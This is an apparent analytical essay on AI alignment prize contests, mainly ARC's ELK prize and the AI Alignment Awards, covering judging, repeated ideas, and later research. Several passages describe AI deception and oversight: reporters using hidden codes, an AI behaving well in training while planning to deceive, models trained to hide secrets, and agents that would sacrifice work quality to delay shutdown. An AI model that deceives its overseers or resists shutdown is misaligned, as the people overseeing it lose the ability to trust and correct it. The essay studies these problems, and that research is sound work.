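ARC sent the entrant some short comments that didn't address the argument. A later reader thought the entry had simplified the problem too much. In the original problem, people can label simple situations correctly and hope the model extends the pattern to complicated ones, but a model with only two facts has no pattern to extend. The entrant's general point also wasn't new to ARC, which had already warned in its rules that better data alone probably wouldn't solve ELK. Still, proofs that a problem has no solution under certain assumptions are a normal part of research, and Friedl and colleagues published one about ELK in 2026. A rigorous version of the entry might have earned a discretionary award for clarifying the problem,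 but it couldn't have met the main rule, which required a strategy.

throwaway8238 didn't take the lack of a detailed reply as a verdict on their ability, given how many submissions ARC had to handle. They later blamed part of the misunderstanding on their own failure to restate the context. An outsider in this position can't easily tell whether the judges found a mistake, had seen the idea before or simply didn't recognise what the entry was trying to do.

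### How consistently did ARC apply the rule?

ARC admitted that its judging involved many "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

Even deciding whether a counterexample was new could be hard. Several entrants proposed penalising a reporter for looking at too many parts of the predictor. ARC found a counterexample with the same structure as one on its list, though not technically identical, and thought it ambiguous whether these entries deserved a prize. Most of them included other ideas that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide.

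One entrant thought that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had misclassified a proposal. The entrant was apparently "P", who ARC says won $10,000 anonymously in the first round. The entrant thought ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could answer at random. A judge replied that ARC had grouped it with reporters that are useful to another AI, where the problem was hidden codes. The entrant argued that hidden codes didn't defeat the proposal either.

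The proposal turned the usual method around. Most entrants wanted to train a reporter that starts with the predictor's internal state and produces an answer. This entrant wanted to train a model that starts with a question and an answer and works out how probable each possible state of the predictor would then be. Bayes' rule turns this into a way of answering questions:

P(answer | question, state) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(state | question, answer)

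Suppose the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the predictor's actual state is 1,000 times as probable if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". The method then answers "no", unless "yes" was more than 1,000 times as likely as "no" to begin with. A hidden code would not improve the model's training score, because the score is best when the model's probabilities are accurate.

The judge admitted misremembering the proposal and described a version of it that would fail. After more exchanges, the judge realised they had been looking at the entrant's second submission all along, while the argument was about the fifth. The judge agreed that the approach seemed more promising than the ones hidden codes could defeat. They sketched another way it could fail, related to a counterexample ARC already knew, but said the sketch wasn't yet a formal description. Nobody in the discussion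 settled whether it worked.

The mistake may not have cost the entrant much money, because ARC paid people roughly what their best entry deserved and this entrant had already won for something else. But the entrant knew a lot about machine learning, and the judge still needed a long discussion to identify the right proposal. The judge would have been less likely to reconsider an entry from someone who wrote in the language of another field or didn't come back to argue.

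### Did a broader question help?

The AI Alignment Awards accepted many more kinds of answer. On goal misgeneralisation, entrants could propose ways to prevent or detect the problem, predict when it was likely to occur, or find new examples of it. On the shutdown problem, they could define the question more rigorously, identify new difficulties or suggest new ways of thinking about it. Both prompts also invited entrants to suggest other ways to make progress.

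The winners were more varied as a result. Perez and his co-authors won with a large collection of test data, which would have been hard to fit into ARC's rule. Two of the ten named winners were philosophers. This is only weak evidence that broader prompts help people from other disciplines, because there were so few winners and the backgrounds of several are unknown.

A broad question gives the judges more to decide. Under the old version of the Awards' rules, about ten students would grade every essay without knowing who had written it, and essays scoring at least 85 would go on to senior judges. Half of the marks were for addressing a core problem or otherwise advancing alignment, and a quarter were for explaining the proposal's limitations. The organisers later said that students would screen entries only if there were a lot of entries.

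The four senior judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. Langosco led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares led the 2015 paper behind the shutdown problem question. They were well qualified to spot an entry that misunderstood the question, but they may have been less open to one that argued for asking it differently.

Machine learning researchers criticised the panel for its lack of publications in their field. One of them, Sam Bowman, was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he thought reduced such concerns by using more precise and partly measurable criteria, a larger and more diverse panel, and reviewers from outside the panel. The Awards' organisers agreed that these features were preferable, other things being equal, but said that nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment precisely enough to measure progress on them.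 This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the winners depended heavily on what four people found convincing.

Koen Holtman, who had published several papers on corrigibility, raised an objection that matters more for outsiders. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that solving alignment requires "an entire scientific revolution", which he considered a minority opinion among safety researchers, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. He also believed that researchers had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility, and that the remaining problem was finding policies to make companies use the known methods even when it costs them money. He wanted to see essays on that problem and offered to join the panel.

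The organisers invited Holtman to send details of his background and said they would often ask people with promising short entries for longer work. Holtman said this made the contest look "less weird". The organisers didn't say how the judges would treat an essay on policy. Two commenters doubted that the technical problem was nearly solved. One of them thought Holtman's work might settle a simplified mathematical version of the problem without showing how to make a real AGI accept correction. If the commenters were right, the judges had good reason to prefer technical entries. But an economist or lawyer couldn't have known from the prompt whether the panel would consider a policy essay relevant.

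### Do experts mark down unfamiliar ideas?

The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 proposals, each about six pages long, with research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The 142 evaluators were accomplished researchers from the same university, but only some had published on these diseases.

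Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal was from an evaluator's expertise by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications.

The experts closest to a proposal's subject scored it most harshly, although people who believe that experts protect their own territory might expect the opposite. Evaluators who had never published on these diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. Scores rose by 1.1 points from the closest match between evaluator and proposal to the most distant, or by 0.86 points after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was in general. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest experts' scores alone moved each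 one by about 32 places on average.

Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. They found no sign that rivalry explained the result. The gap didn't depend on an evaluator's seniority, for instance, and the closest experts weren't especially harsh towards novel proposals.

Novelty had the opposite effect overall. Boudreau and colleagues measured it as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals did worse. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel.

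This result is less secure than the one about expertise, because the experiment could randomize evaluators but not novelty. It comes from only 689 of the scores and depends on adjustments for the topic, the author's record and the way the proposal was written. Without those adjustments, the estimated penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The most novel proposals may also have been worse on average.

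An economist's answer to ELK would be far from the judges' expertise and would probably combine ideas that nobody had put together before. If alignment judges behaved like these medical researchers, the distance would help the economist and the novelty would hurt, but we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger. The experiment is still evidence against the simple view that experts reject whatever is unlike their own work. Other research is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues cite Li's study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health, in which reviewers favoured researchers close to their own field. Those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them with one another, as judges of an alignment prize might.

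Scoring a proposal for impact is also very different from looking for a counterexample to it. A medical evaluator who was unsure about an unusual proposal could give it a six. ARC had to decide whether an entry was a strategy that survived its list of counterexamples. If an entry wasn't a strategy at all, the judges couldn't be more generous to it because it was far from their expertise.

### In defence of a strict rule

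Judges who rely on their general impression of quality often disagree. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers of scientific work agreed very little, sometimes barely more than chance. In their own experiment, differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, while differences between the evaluators explained 19%. An entrant's success in a contest judged this way therefore depends on who the judges are as well as on the quality of the idea.

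ARC's rule left less to luck. Every entrant had the same list of counterexample features and could test an idea against it before submitting. A strategy had to survive the list to be eligible for a prize, whether it came from a student or a famous professor. The rule was also quick to apply because one counterexample was enough to reject an entry. Several commenters praised how quickly ARC got through 197 proposals.

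The rule was especially good at exposing vague ideas. A panel may like an essay saying that developers should give an AI better incentives, or learn from how scientists check one another's work, without being able to say what anyone should do next. ARC asked for enough detail to understand how to carry out the proposal. An entrant who recommended a penalty to favour honest reporters was supposed to have at least one concrete case in which it did so. ARC would accept a less detailed, broad idea only if the entrant supplied a new counterexample showing why the whole approach fails. These demands made it harder for outsiders to enter, but protected those with precise ideas from losing to better writers.

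This defence is strong for training methods but weaker for other kinds of answer, because a rule can be the same for everyone and still suit some professions much better than others. The dispute over the Bayesian proposal also shows that ARC's judges sometimes needed a long conversation to apply the rule. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky describes the contest as mostly a search for people to hire, which makes the rule easier to justify. But a contest that finds an economist who would be good at ARC's work may not show what economics could add to it.

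A prize can set a strict standard and still ask a question that people outside alignment research would recognise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered a prize for solving problems in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. *Matrix completion prize results* includes three $500 awards for partial contributions. Elad Hazan received one for solving a related problem and pointing to a relevant paper, two people shared another for an analysis they had posted as a comment, and Shalev Ben-David received the third for showing how to reduce the task to another mathematical problem. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. Mathematicians could understand the problems without first learning what a reporter or a human simulator is, so their failure to find an easy answer was better evidence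 that there wasn't one.

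## What does it mean that most entries repeated known ideas?

Most entries to the ELK prize explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had also considered, but several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples its researchers hadn't seen before. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how many entrants would arrive separately at the same ideas.

The awards give a rough idea of how substantial the new material was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had offered $50,000 for a strong idea that it hadn't considered, but nobody won more than $20,000. So the entries included new tricks but no new approach that met this standard. The smaller awards are a poor measure of novelty, because ARC also offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas it already had.

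ARC found that the entries resembled both its own ideas and one another, but either could have been true alone. For example, 197 people could have sent the same proposal without ARC ever having thought of it, or 197 different proposals that ARC had already written down. ARC published no counts for either finding and no full list of what it had considered before the contest, so readers have to trust its memory. Researchers who recognise a rough version of their own idea in someone else's proposal may also overlook how the proposal differs.

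ARC's way of sorting the entries also made them look more alike. It divided about 90% of the submissions into 16 families by the counterexample that defeats them. One family contains the proposals that reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, whether that AI guesses the predictor's activations, forecasts what the cameras will show, or attacks or defends the vault's sensors. A security engineer might see these as different projects, but ARC grouped them because they were conceptually similar and faced the same difficulty. Sorting the entries by how they were designed would probably have produced more families. ARC may also have put the Bayesian proposal in the wrong family.

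But some of the convergence was real. One entrant wanted to pass the AI's message through a chain of reporters, as in the game of telephone, so that a hidden code would be unlikely to survive. After reading the results, the entrant thought this idea hardly differed from the proposals that used a second AI. Another commenter suggested giving one AI's notes to another AI for much the same reason.

### Why might the entries have overlapped?

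ELK may have few workable approaches, and anyone who thinks about it for long enough will find them. In that case, nobody has much to add to this problem, including outsiders. Or the contestants may have thought alike because they had read the same forums and learned the same methods, which would be a reason to look for people who hadn't. The format of the contest may instead have led everyone to the same ideas, whatever their background, and then the overlap would be weak evidence about both the problem and the contestants.

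These explanations make different predictions:

| | Few workable approaches | Contestants thought alike | The format steered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from other fields enter under the same rules | Same ideas | New ideas | Mostly the same ideas |
| The same people enter under different rules | Same ideas | Mostly the same ideas | New ideas |
| Research continues after the contest | It returns to the same families | New ideas come when new people join | New ideas come when researchers drop the rules |

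Nobody has run the contests in the first two rows. But before the ELK prize, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants that it had explored "only a small fraction" of a large space of possible training strategies. Suppose the fraction was a tenth. If the entrants had picked strategies at random from the whole space, about 90% of their proposals would have been new to ARC. Since most were not, either the space was much smaller than ARC believed, or the entrants concentrated on the same part of it as ARC.

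The contest's format gave entrants good reason to repeat known ideas. The ELK report described a series of training methods and explained how each could fail. In another post before the contest, ARC restated proposals by four other researchers, again with counterexamples. In the rules, ARC told entrants to look inside the model rather than rely on better data. It also explained how to test a regulariser, an extra reward or penalty that makes training favour one kind of solution. Many entries were regularisers, including Sam Marks's penalty for sudden jumps in the reporter's answers.

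Several of the families in the results also came directly from ARC's writing. The report had already suggested penalising a reporter for relying on parts of the predictor close to its final output, and a number of entrants proposed other ways to use the same idea. Two entrants modified its suggestion of penalising any reporter that works with many different predictors. The report had also discussed giving human judges AI assistants, and an earlier post had covered sensors that are harder to tamper with. People who learn a problem from worked examples will naturally try to repair one of them.

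ARC might have made the entries even more similar by publicising popular ideas. Its rules allowed it to describe such an idea in a comment, along with a counterexample that all later entries would have to address. This saved people from repeating a mistake, but it also gave them another example to modify.

Workable approaches may still be scarce. ARC may have included those examples because they are the natural things to try, and people would then have thought of them anyway. ARC could have tested this by describing the problem to a separate group without showing them any solutions.

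There is less evidence on whether the contestants thought alike. At least 12 of the 34 winners had ties to the alignment community, but the backgrounds of most entrants are unknown. Some entrants influenced one another, as when Scott Viteri's comment influenced David Dalrymple. When people share ideas like this, three similar proposals might come from one person's discovery that two others built on.

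### How many ideas did everyone miss?

Ecologists who can't count every animal in a forest use overlap to estimate how much remains undiscovered, and two of their methods also work for ideas.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of items seen

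If four of ten proposals use one idea, three use another, and the remaining three each use an idea of their own, the estimate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. This is because if we picked one of the ten at random and treated it as the last to arrive, there would be a 30% chance that its idea would appear in none of the other nine.

ARC's 16 families cover about 90% of the 197 ELK proposals, which leaves about 20. If those 20 were all different from one another, and every family had at least two members, the chance that the next proposal would be of a new kind was about 20 ÷ 197, or 10%. If some of the 20 were alike, the chance was lower. So another 50 proposals from similar people would have included at most about five of a kind that ARC hadn't received.

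The ceiling depends on how finely ARC sorted the entries. If a more detailed classification had found, say, 40 ideas within the families that each came from only one person, the estimate would be 60 ÷ 197, or 30%. A new kind of proposal also needn't be good, or new to ARC. Most importantly for the question about outsiders, the estimate applies only to more entries from the same pool, not to what people outside that pool might propose.

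The other method, capture–recapture, compares two searches of the same place. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them, then sees how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that ARC has 20 ideas, the entrants have 15, and 12 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The entrants found 12 of ARC's 20 ideas, or 60%, so if they were equally likely to find any idea, their 15 should be about 60% of everything there is to find:

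estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Between them, the two groups have 23 different ideas (20 + 15 − 12), so only about two would be missing. This estimate is not strong evidence that ELK has few approaches, because it rests on an assumption that is probably false, that ideas ARC has found are no easier for the entrants to find than ideas ARC has missed. The next table shows an invented case with the same overlap.

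| | Ideas that exist | Found by ARC | Found by entrants | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ideas | 20 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Hard ideas | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The formula still gives 25, but there are 100 ideas and 77 are missing, nearly all of them hard. When two groups find the same things easy, the estimate is too low, and the more alike they think, the larger the error. Adding more entrants of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would find the last easy idea and make the search look even more complete. A group that found different things easy could reveal it, which is the main argument for inviting people from other fields.

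An overall rate of new ideas can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of the 197 entries come from outsiders and each has a 30% chance of containing something new, while the other 187 have a 2% chance each. The expected number of new ideas is 3 from the outsiders and 3.74 from everyone else. The total is 6.74, or 3.4% of all entries. An organiser who saw only the total would correctly report that nearly all the entries repeated known ideas, even though the outsiders were 15 times as likely to contribute something new.

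The example doesn't show that outsiders did better in the ELK prize. The 3.4% could also arise if everyone had the same chance, or if outsiders had none. As with the lists of winners, nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing how many outsiders entered and which ideas were theirs.

### Is so much repetition unusual?

People who work separately on the same task don't always repeat one another much. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, examined five collections totaling 1,368 ideas for new products and businesses, which people had generated in parallel. They found only a little repetition, even when the task was narrow. From the overlap, they estimated that there were about 1,000 distinct ideas in one narrow area and more than 2,000 in two broader ones.

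ELK entrants seem to have repeated one another far more, partly because Kornish and Ulrich counted ideas as the same only if they were very similar, whereas ARC grouped ideas into broad families. It is also much easier to think of a product that nobody else has suggested than a training method that works under nine unfavourable assumptions. The comparison suggests that the overlap came from ELK's problem or its rules, since people working in parallel can easily produce varied ideas when the task allows it.

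Kornish and Ulrich also found that more unusual ideas were not generally judged more valuable. An idea that many people have separately may just be a good one. So repetition is not much of a criticism of the ELK entrants, especially since ARC wanted to find people who could do its kind of research. But it makes the entries weaker evidence that outsiders can supply what ARC lacks.

A contest that ARC ran in 2026 shows how much can be missing even when the known entries converge. ARC's partner, AIcrowd, asked entrants to predict the average activity of the neurons in a network with random weights. A program scored the predictions by their error and the computing power they used. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant wrote with help from a language model, reviewed the public write-ups from the first phase. Two teams had independently built the same set of 66,048 test directions,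 and five had run into the same limit on one popular technique.

Those write-ups were a poor guide to what the whole field had tried, though a reader might have concluded from them that the entrants had nearly exhausted the problem. The leaders had published nothing, and their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than the lowest in any write-up. The participant couldn't tell whether the leaders had a much better technique or had partly fitted their answers to quirks of the test. ARC read every ELK submission, so it wasn't missing entries in this way, but it could only see the ideas that people had chosen to send.

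### Did ARC's later work come from the contest?

If an entrant had found an important approach that the judges undervalued, it might have turned up later in ARC's own research. By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on one approach to ELK. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it using the example of the diamond in the vault. Researchers start with cases where the diamond looks safe and really is. They then look for the mechanism inside the predictor that makes it expect to see the diamond, which might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.

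When a new plan also seems to keep the diamond safe, they check whether the same explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture is just as steady, but now the reason is that the robber made a fake that reflects light in the same way. The system raises an alarm because this reason is unusual. Nobody has to describe the trick in advance or train a reporter to recognise it.

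The researchers may not know which reasons are the good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the diamond looks safe in 60% of the training cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 39.95% because the lock held, and in 0.05% because of undetected tampering. The researchers know only that bad reasons account for at most 0.1% of cases, so they consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9%. The first two reasons together cover 99.95%, so they form one such set. If those two reasons can't explain why the diamond looks safe under the new plan, the system treats the plan as suspicious.

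A clever new defence would also set off the alarm, because it too is an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe. ARC suggested comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, which is that the diamond is still there. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC hadn't worked out whether it could make this idea precise.

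None of the 16 families in the contest results is built on this approach. The closest used the reporter to make small changes to the predictor's state and then checked whether the consequences were plausible, which also requires knowing what causes what inside the predictor. One of the roughly 20 proposals outside the families may have come closer. But the ELK report had already called the approach the top candidate for a solution, so ARC didn't need an entrant to suggest it. In the comments on the November post, Christiano traced the approach to an appendix of the report. He said ARC had started with simple options that didn't require solving philosophical problems or building complicated new machinery, and had since "given up on the easy outs".

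So the entrants mostly worked on simple options and left alone the approach that ARC thought most promising, although they could all read about it. The prize's format explains this better than a shortage of approaches does. An entrant can write up a new penalty in 30 hours and test it against ARC's list of counterexamples. But defining what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour is a research programme, and in late 2022 ARC still had no adequate definition.

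Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation, so the problem ARC ended up with was closer to their expertise than most of the winning entries were. A philosopher would still have had to help turn the idea into mathematics, and might have failed. But the contest gave philosophers little reason to try, and we can't tell from its results how they would have done.

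Two winners of the ELK prize helped test the new approach. Ramana Kumar suggested that an explanation might describe parts of the network that only happen to track real objects in the training cases, so it could still apply after someone had stolen the diamond. Vikrant Varma added the case of an AI that behaves well in training because it is already planning to deceive people. Christiano thought the approach could handle Varma's case, and he couldn't construct a concrete example of Kumar's. Both men worked at DeepMind, so their comments are evidence that the contest's winners could contribute, but not that outsiders could.

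The approach is no longer central to ARC's research. It was still a main line of work when Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu about it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which tested the idea on language models, found that it may suit low-stakes uses but is not yet ready for high-stakes ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes it as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

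ARC's research now centres on the matching sampling principle. This conjecture holds that, for any neural network design, some method can estimate a typical network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as running it on sample inputs. The aim is to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, according to *Returning to ARC*. The people who judged in 2022 which ELK ideas were familiar therefore still don't have a solution, and they have changed their approach at least twice.

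### Have new ideas appeared elsewhere?

If ELK has few workable approaches, later researchers should keep rediscovering the ones from the contest, and at least one group has done so. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, and telling the model which quality to aim for each time. Developers then ask the trained model to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator, hoping it will draw on knowledge that the real evaluators lacked.

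Entrants to the ELK prize had proposed almost the same thing. They wanted to label each training answer with how careful the human judge had been, then ask for answers at a level of care that no human could reach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that the model might learn how the labels were produced, and could then treat a label it had never seen in training as a mistake and behave unpredictably. The 2026 method may still be useful with current models, since ARC's objection concerned only the worst case. But the idea's reappearance four years later suggests that people tend to reach it independently.

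Other researchers have tried approaches that the contest families don't cover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second personality that can access the model's internal state and reports what the main personality leaves out. It builds on several earlier findings, including one from 2024 that a simple statistical test on a model's activations can recover correct answers even when the model's output is wrong. *MechELK* (2026) locates the parts of a model that seem to hold a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and adjusts its activations to bring the knowledge out. It reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

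Some of the new methods use only the model's behaviour. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract such secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it finish. ARC had told entrants that it would hold proposals based only on behaviour to a higher standard, so an entrant who thought of this method in 2022 would have had little reason to submit it.

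These methods suggest that there are more than a few ways to find out what a model knows. They are weaker evidence that there are more than a few ways to solve the problem ARC set, because Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets themselves and so could check every answer. ELK is hardest when humans can't check, and ARC wrote in 2022 that the models of the time didn't yet pose hard cases of it. A visitor to ARC found that ELK made sense as philosophy but was difficult to turn into experiments on current models (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025). The proof by Friedl and colleagues also rules out one large class of solutions to the strict problem, those that rely only on feedback about behaviour.

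The later history therefore suggests that entries repeated known ideas mainly because of the contest's format, and partly because there were few approaches to the worst case. New ideas came once researchers stopped requiring a method to work in every conceivable world and started testing methods on real models. Most of this work came from machine learning researchers, who were already well represented among the contest's winners. Since people from the same discipline later found new approaches, we don't need to assume that the 2022 entrants all thought alike to explain why their proposals were similar.

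## What do the outsiders who did well show?

An outsider can succeed only if every stage of a contest works, so a few strong entries from philosophers or economists could be better evidence of what outsiders can contribute than many failures. How much each entry shows depends on what the winner's discipline contributed to it, how far the winner was from the alignment community, and whether the work held up afterwards.

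### Elliott Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley won $16,000 from the AI Alignment Awards, more than anyone else in that contest. His entry addressed the shutdown problem, which he defined as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that wants the button pressed is also a problem, because it may try to get itself switched off instead of doing its work.

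His entry contained two theorems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, expanded them to three and published them in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

The first theorem is about an agent that can interfere with whether people press the button. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance they press it if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to stop them, and 90% if it tries to make them press. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to stop them, and one that prefers to shut down will try to make them press. People can count on the agent to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind the act of interfering itself.

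According to the second theorem, a useful agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose its job is to discover facts. It can discover between zero and five, in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to either. So for each of the six short lives, it can be indifferent to at most one of the six long lives. That makes at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length of life to the other.

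The third theorem makes it more likely that a useful agent would gain more than it lost by interfering, because useful agents have to be patient. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 facts to stop people from shutting it down before tomorrow.

The theorems also help find a solution, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. Thornley looked for an assumption that developers could train an agent to violate without making it useless. He chose completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal.

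People often violate completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips would improve the mint, but the person might still pick at random between it and the pistachio. If they had valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, the chips would have made them choose the mint.

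Thornley wants agents to treat any two lives of different lengths in this way, however much better one of them becomes. Such an agent would still prefer five facts to four when the two lives are the same length, so it could do good work. But it wouldn't give up anything to make its life longer or shorter.

A standard objection to incomplete preferences in decision theory is that they can leave someone worse off. Someone with mint ice cream with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. A capable agent might notice this risk and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing the second swap. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices affect present preferences like this. Thornley answers that developers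 only need an agent that behaves this way, whether or not it counts as rational.

### What did philosophy supply?

Thornley wrote his thesis on population axiology, the study of how to rank possible populations, according to OOC DTP's *Elliott Thornley*, a profile from his time as a doctoral student. One view in the field is that we can compare populations of the same size but not of different sizes. Thornley notes that his proposal has the same structure, with lengths of life in place of numbers of people. He may not have got the idea from that view, but most machine learning researchers wouldn't have known it, or the long debate about sticking to plans.

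The contest's question suited Thornley unusually well, though. The 2015 paper behind it contained theorems about agents that maximise expected utility, so alignment researchers had framed the problem in terms of decision theory before he arrived. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 on the same question with another proof about preferences. Thornley also cites a 2019 piece on incomplete preferences by John Wentworth, who became one of the contest's judges. Alignment researchers therefore already knew the idea, and Thornley worked out how it might solve this problem.

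### How far outside the community was he?

Thornley had close ties to effective altruism when he entered. As a student, he was a scholar at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which studied how to do the most good, and he became a research fellow there in 2023. He posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as EJT in 2021 and March 2023. He wrote there that his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would mostly be about AI from then on.

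He had also begun to retrain. In 2023 he was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco (University of Oxford, *Elliott Thornley*). The fellowship offered philosophers $60,000 and a housing stipend to work on conceptual problems from January to August (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). Guest speakers included the DeepMind alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*). Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship as part of a $1,433,000 grant (Good Ventures, 2023, *Center for AI Safety*).

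The AI Alignment Awards closed on 1 May, so Thornley could have spent up to four months on the fellowship before he entered. In February he had published a draft on the closely related question of whether agents that break the usual rules of rational preference are bound to lose out. The fellowship offered almost four times as much as his prize, whether or not he won.

This makes Thornley poor evidence about philosophers who learn of a problem from a contest announcement, but better evidence on whether a clever outsider can learn where the difficulty lies, which Yudkowsky's argument leaves open. He came from another field, had paid time and access to specialists, and then did work that the judges valued. Nate Soares, who led the 2015 paper and judged the entry, praised him for separating the problem into assumptions and arguing coherently about which ones to weaken, but wanted a shorter entry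 that explored the consequences in more depth.

Thornley wasn't the only fellow to produce something. The Center for AI Safety reports that the fellows wrote 18 papers between them, and another fellow, Simon Goldstein, co-wrote a different proposal for the shutdown problem. This weakens the objection that the fellowship, which selected Thornley from a pool of applicants, may simply have found someone with rare ability.

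### Did Thornley's work last?

Thornley has kept working on the problem for more than three years and is now at MIT. He and his co-authors have turned the proposal into a training method. An agent goes through the same small task many times without remembering earlier attempts, and gets less reward each time it repeats a lifespan. It can't alternate between lifespans because it can't remember the last one, so its best strategy is to choose a lifespan at random and then do as well as it can within it.

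Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown. The agents learned to vary their lifespans and to collect coins effectively. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks, including language models. In October 2026 the team found that the order of the options partly explained some of its language model results. It reran those experiments with larger models and with the options in random order.

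The updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the results below. The researchers asked each model to choose when it would shut down and what quality of work it would deliver. A neutrality score of 0 means a model always chose the same lifespan, and 1 means it chose each lifespan half the time. A split of 75% to 25% would score 0.81. Usefulness compares the work with the best the model could have done in the lifespan it chose.

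| Model | Neutrality after ordinary training | Neutrality after the new method | Usefulness after the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.993 |

A harder test measured whether the models would sacrifice quality to influence their shutdown, a choice they hadn't practised in training. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, and can spend time on a script that reduces this to 25%. The script lowers the quality of its work by two points whether the shutdown comes early or late, but raises its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, because a later shutdown allows much better work. A neutral agent should decline. Compared with ordinary training, the new method lowered the share of answers that accepted such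 trade-offs by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the gain from accepting was small.

These are promising results for an idea that began in a contest essay. But the language models answered written questions, and an agent with real access to its own off switch might behave differently.

The most detailed criticism comes from another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), who doesn't dispute the proofs in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* but argues that they show little about catastrophe. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want will also have a reason to obey. Thorstad thinks any argument from the theorems to catastrophe must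 also show that future agents will badly misunderstand human wishes or be largely indifferent to them.

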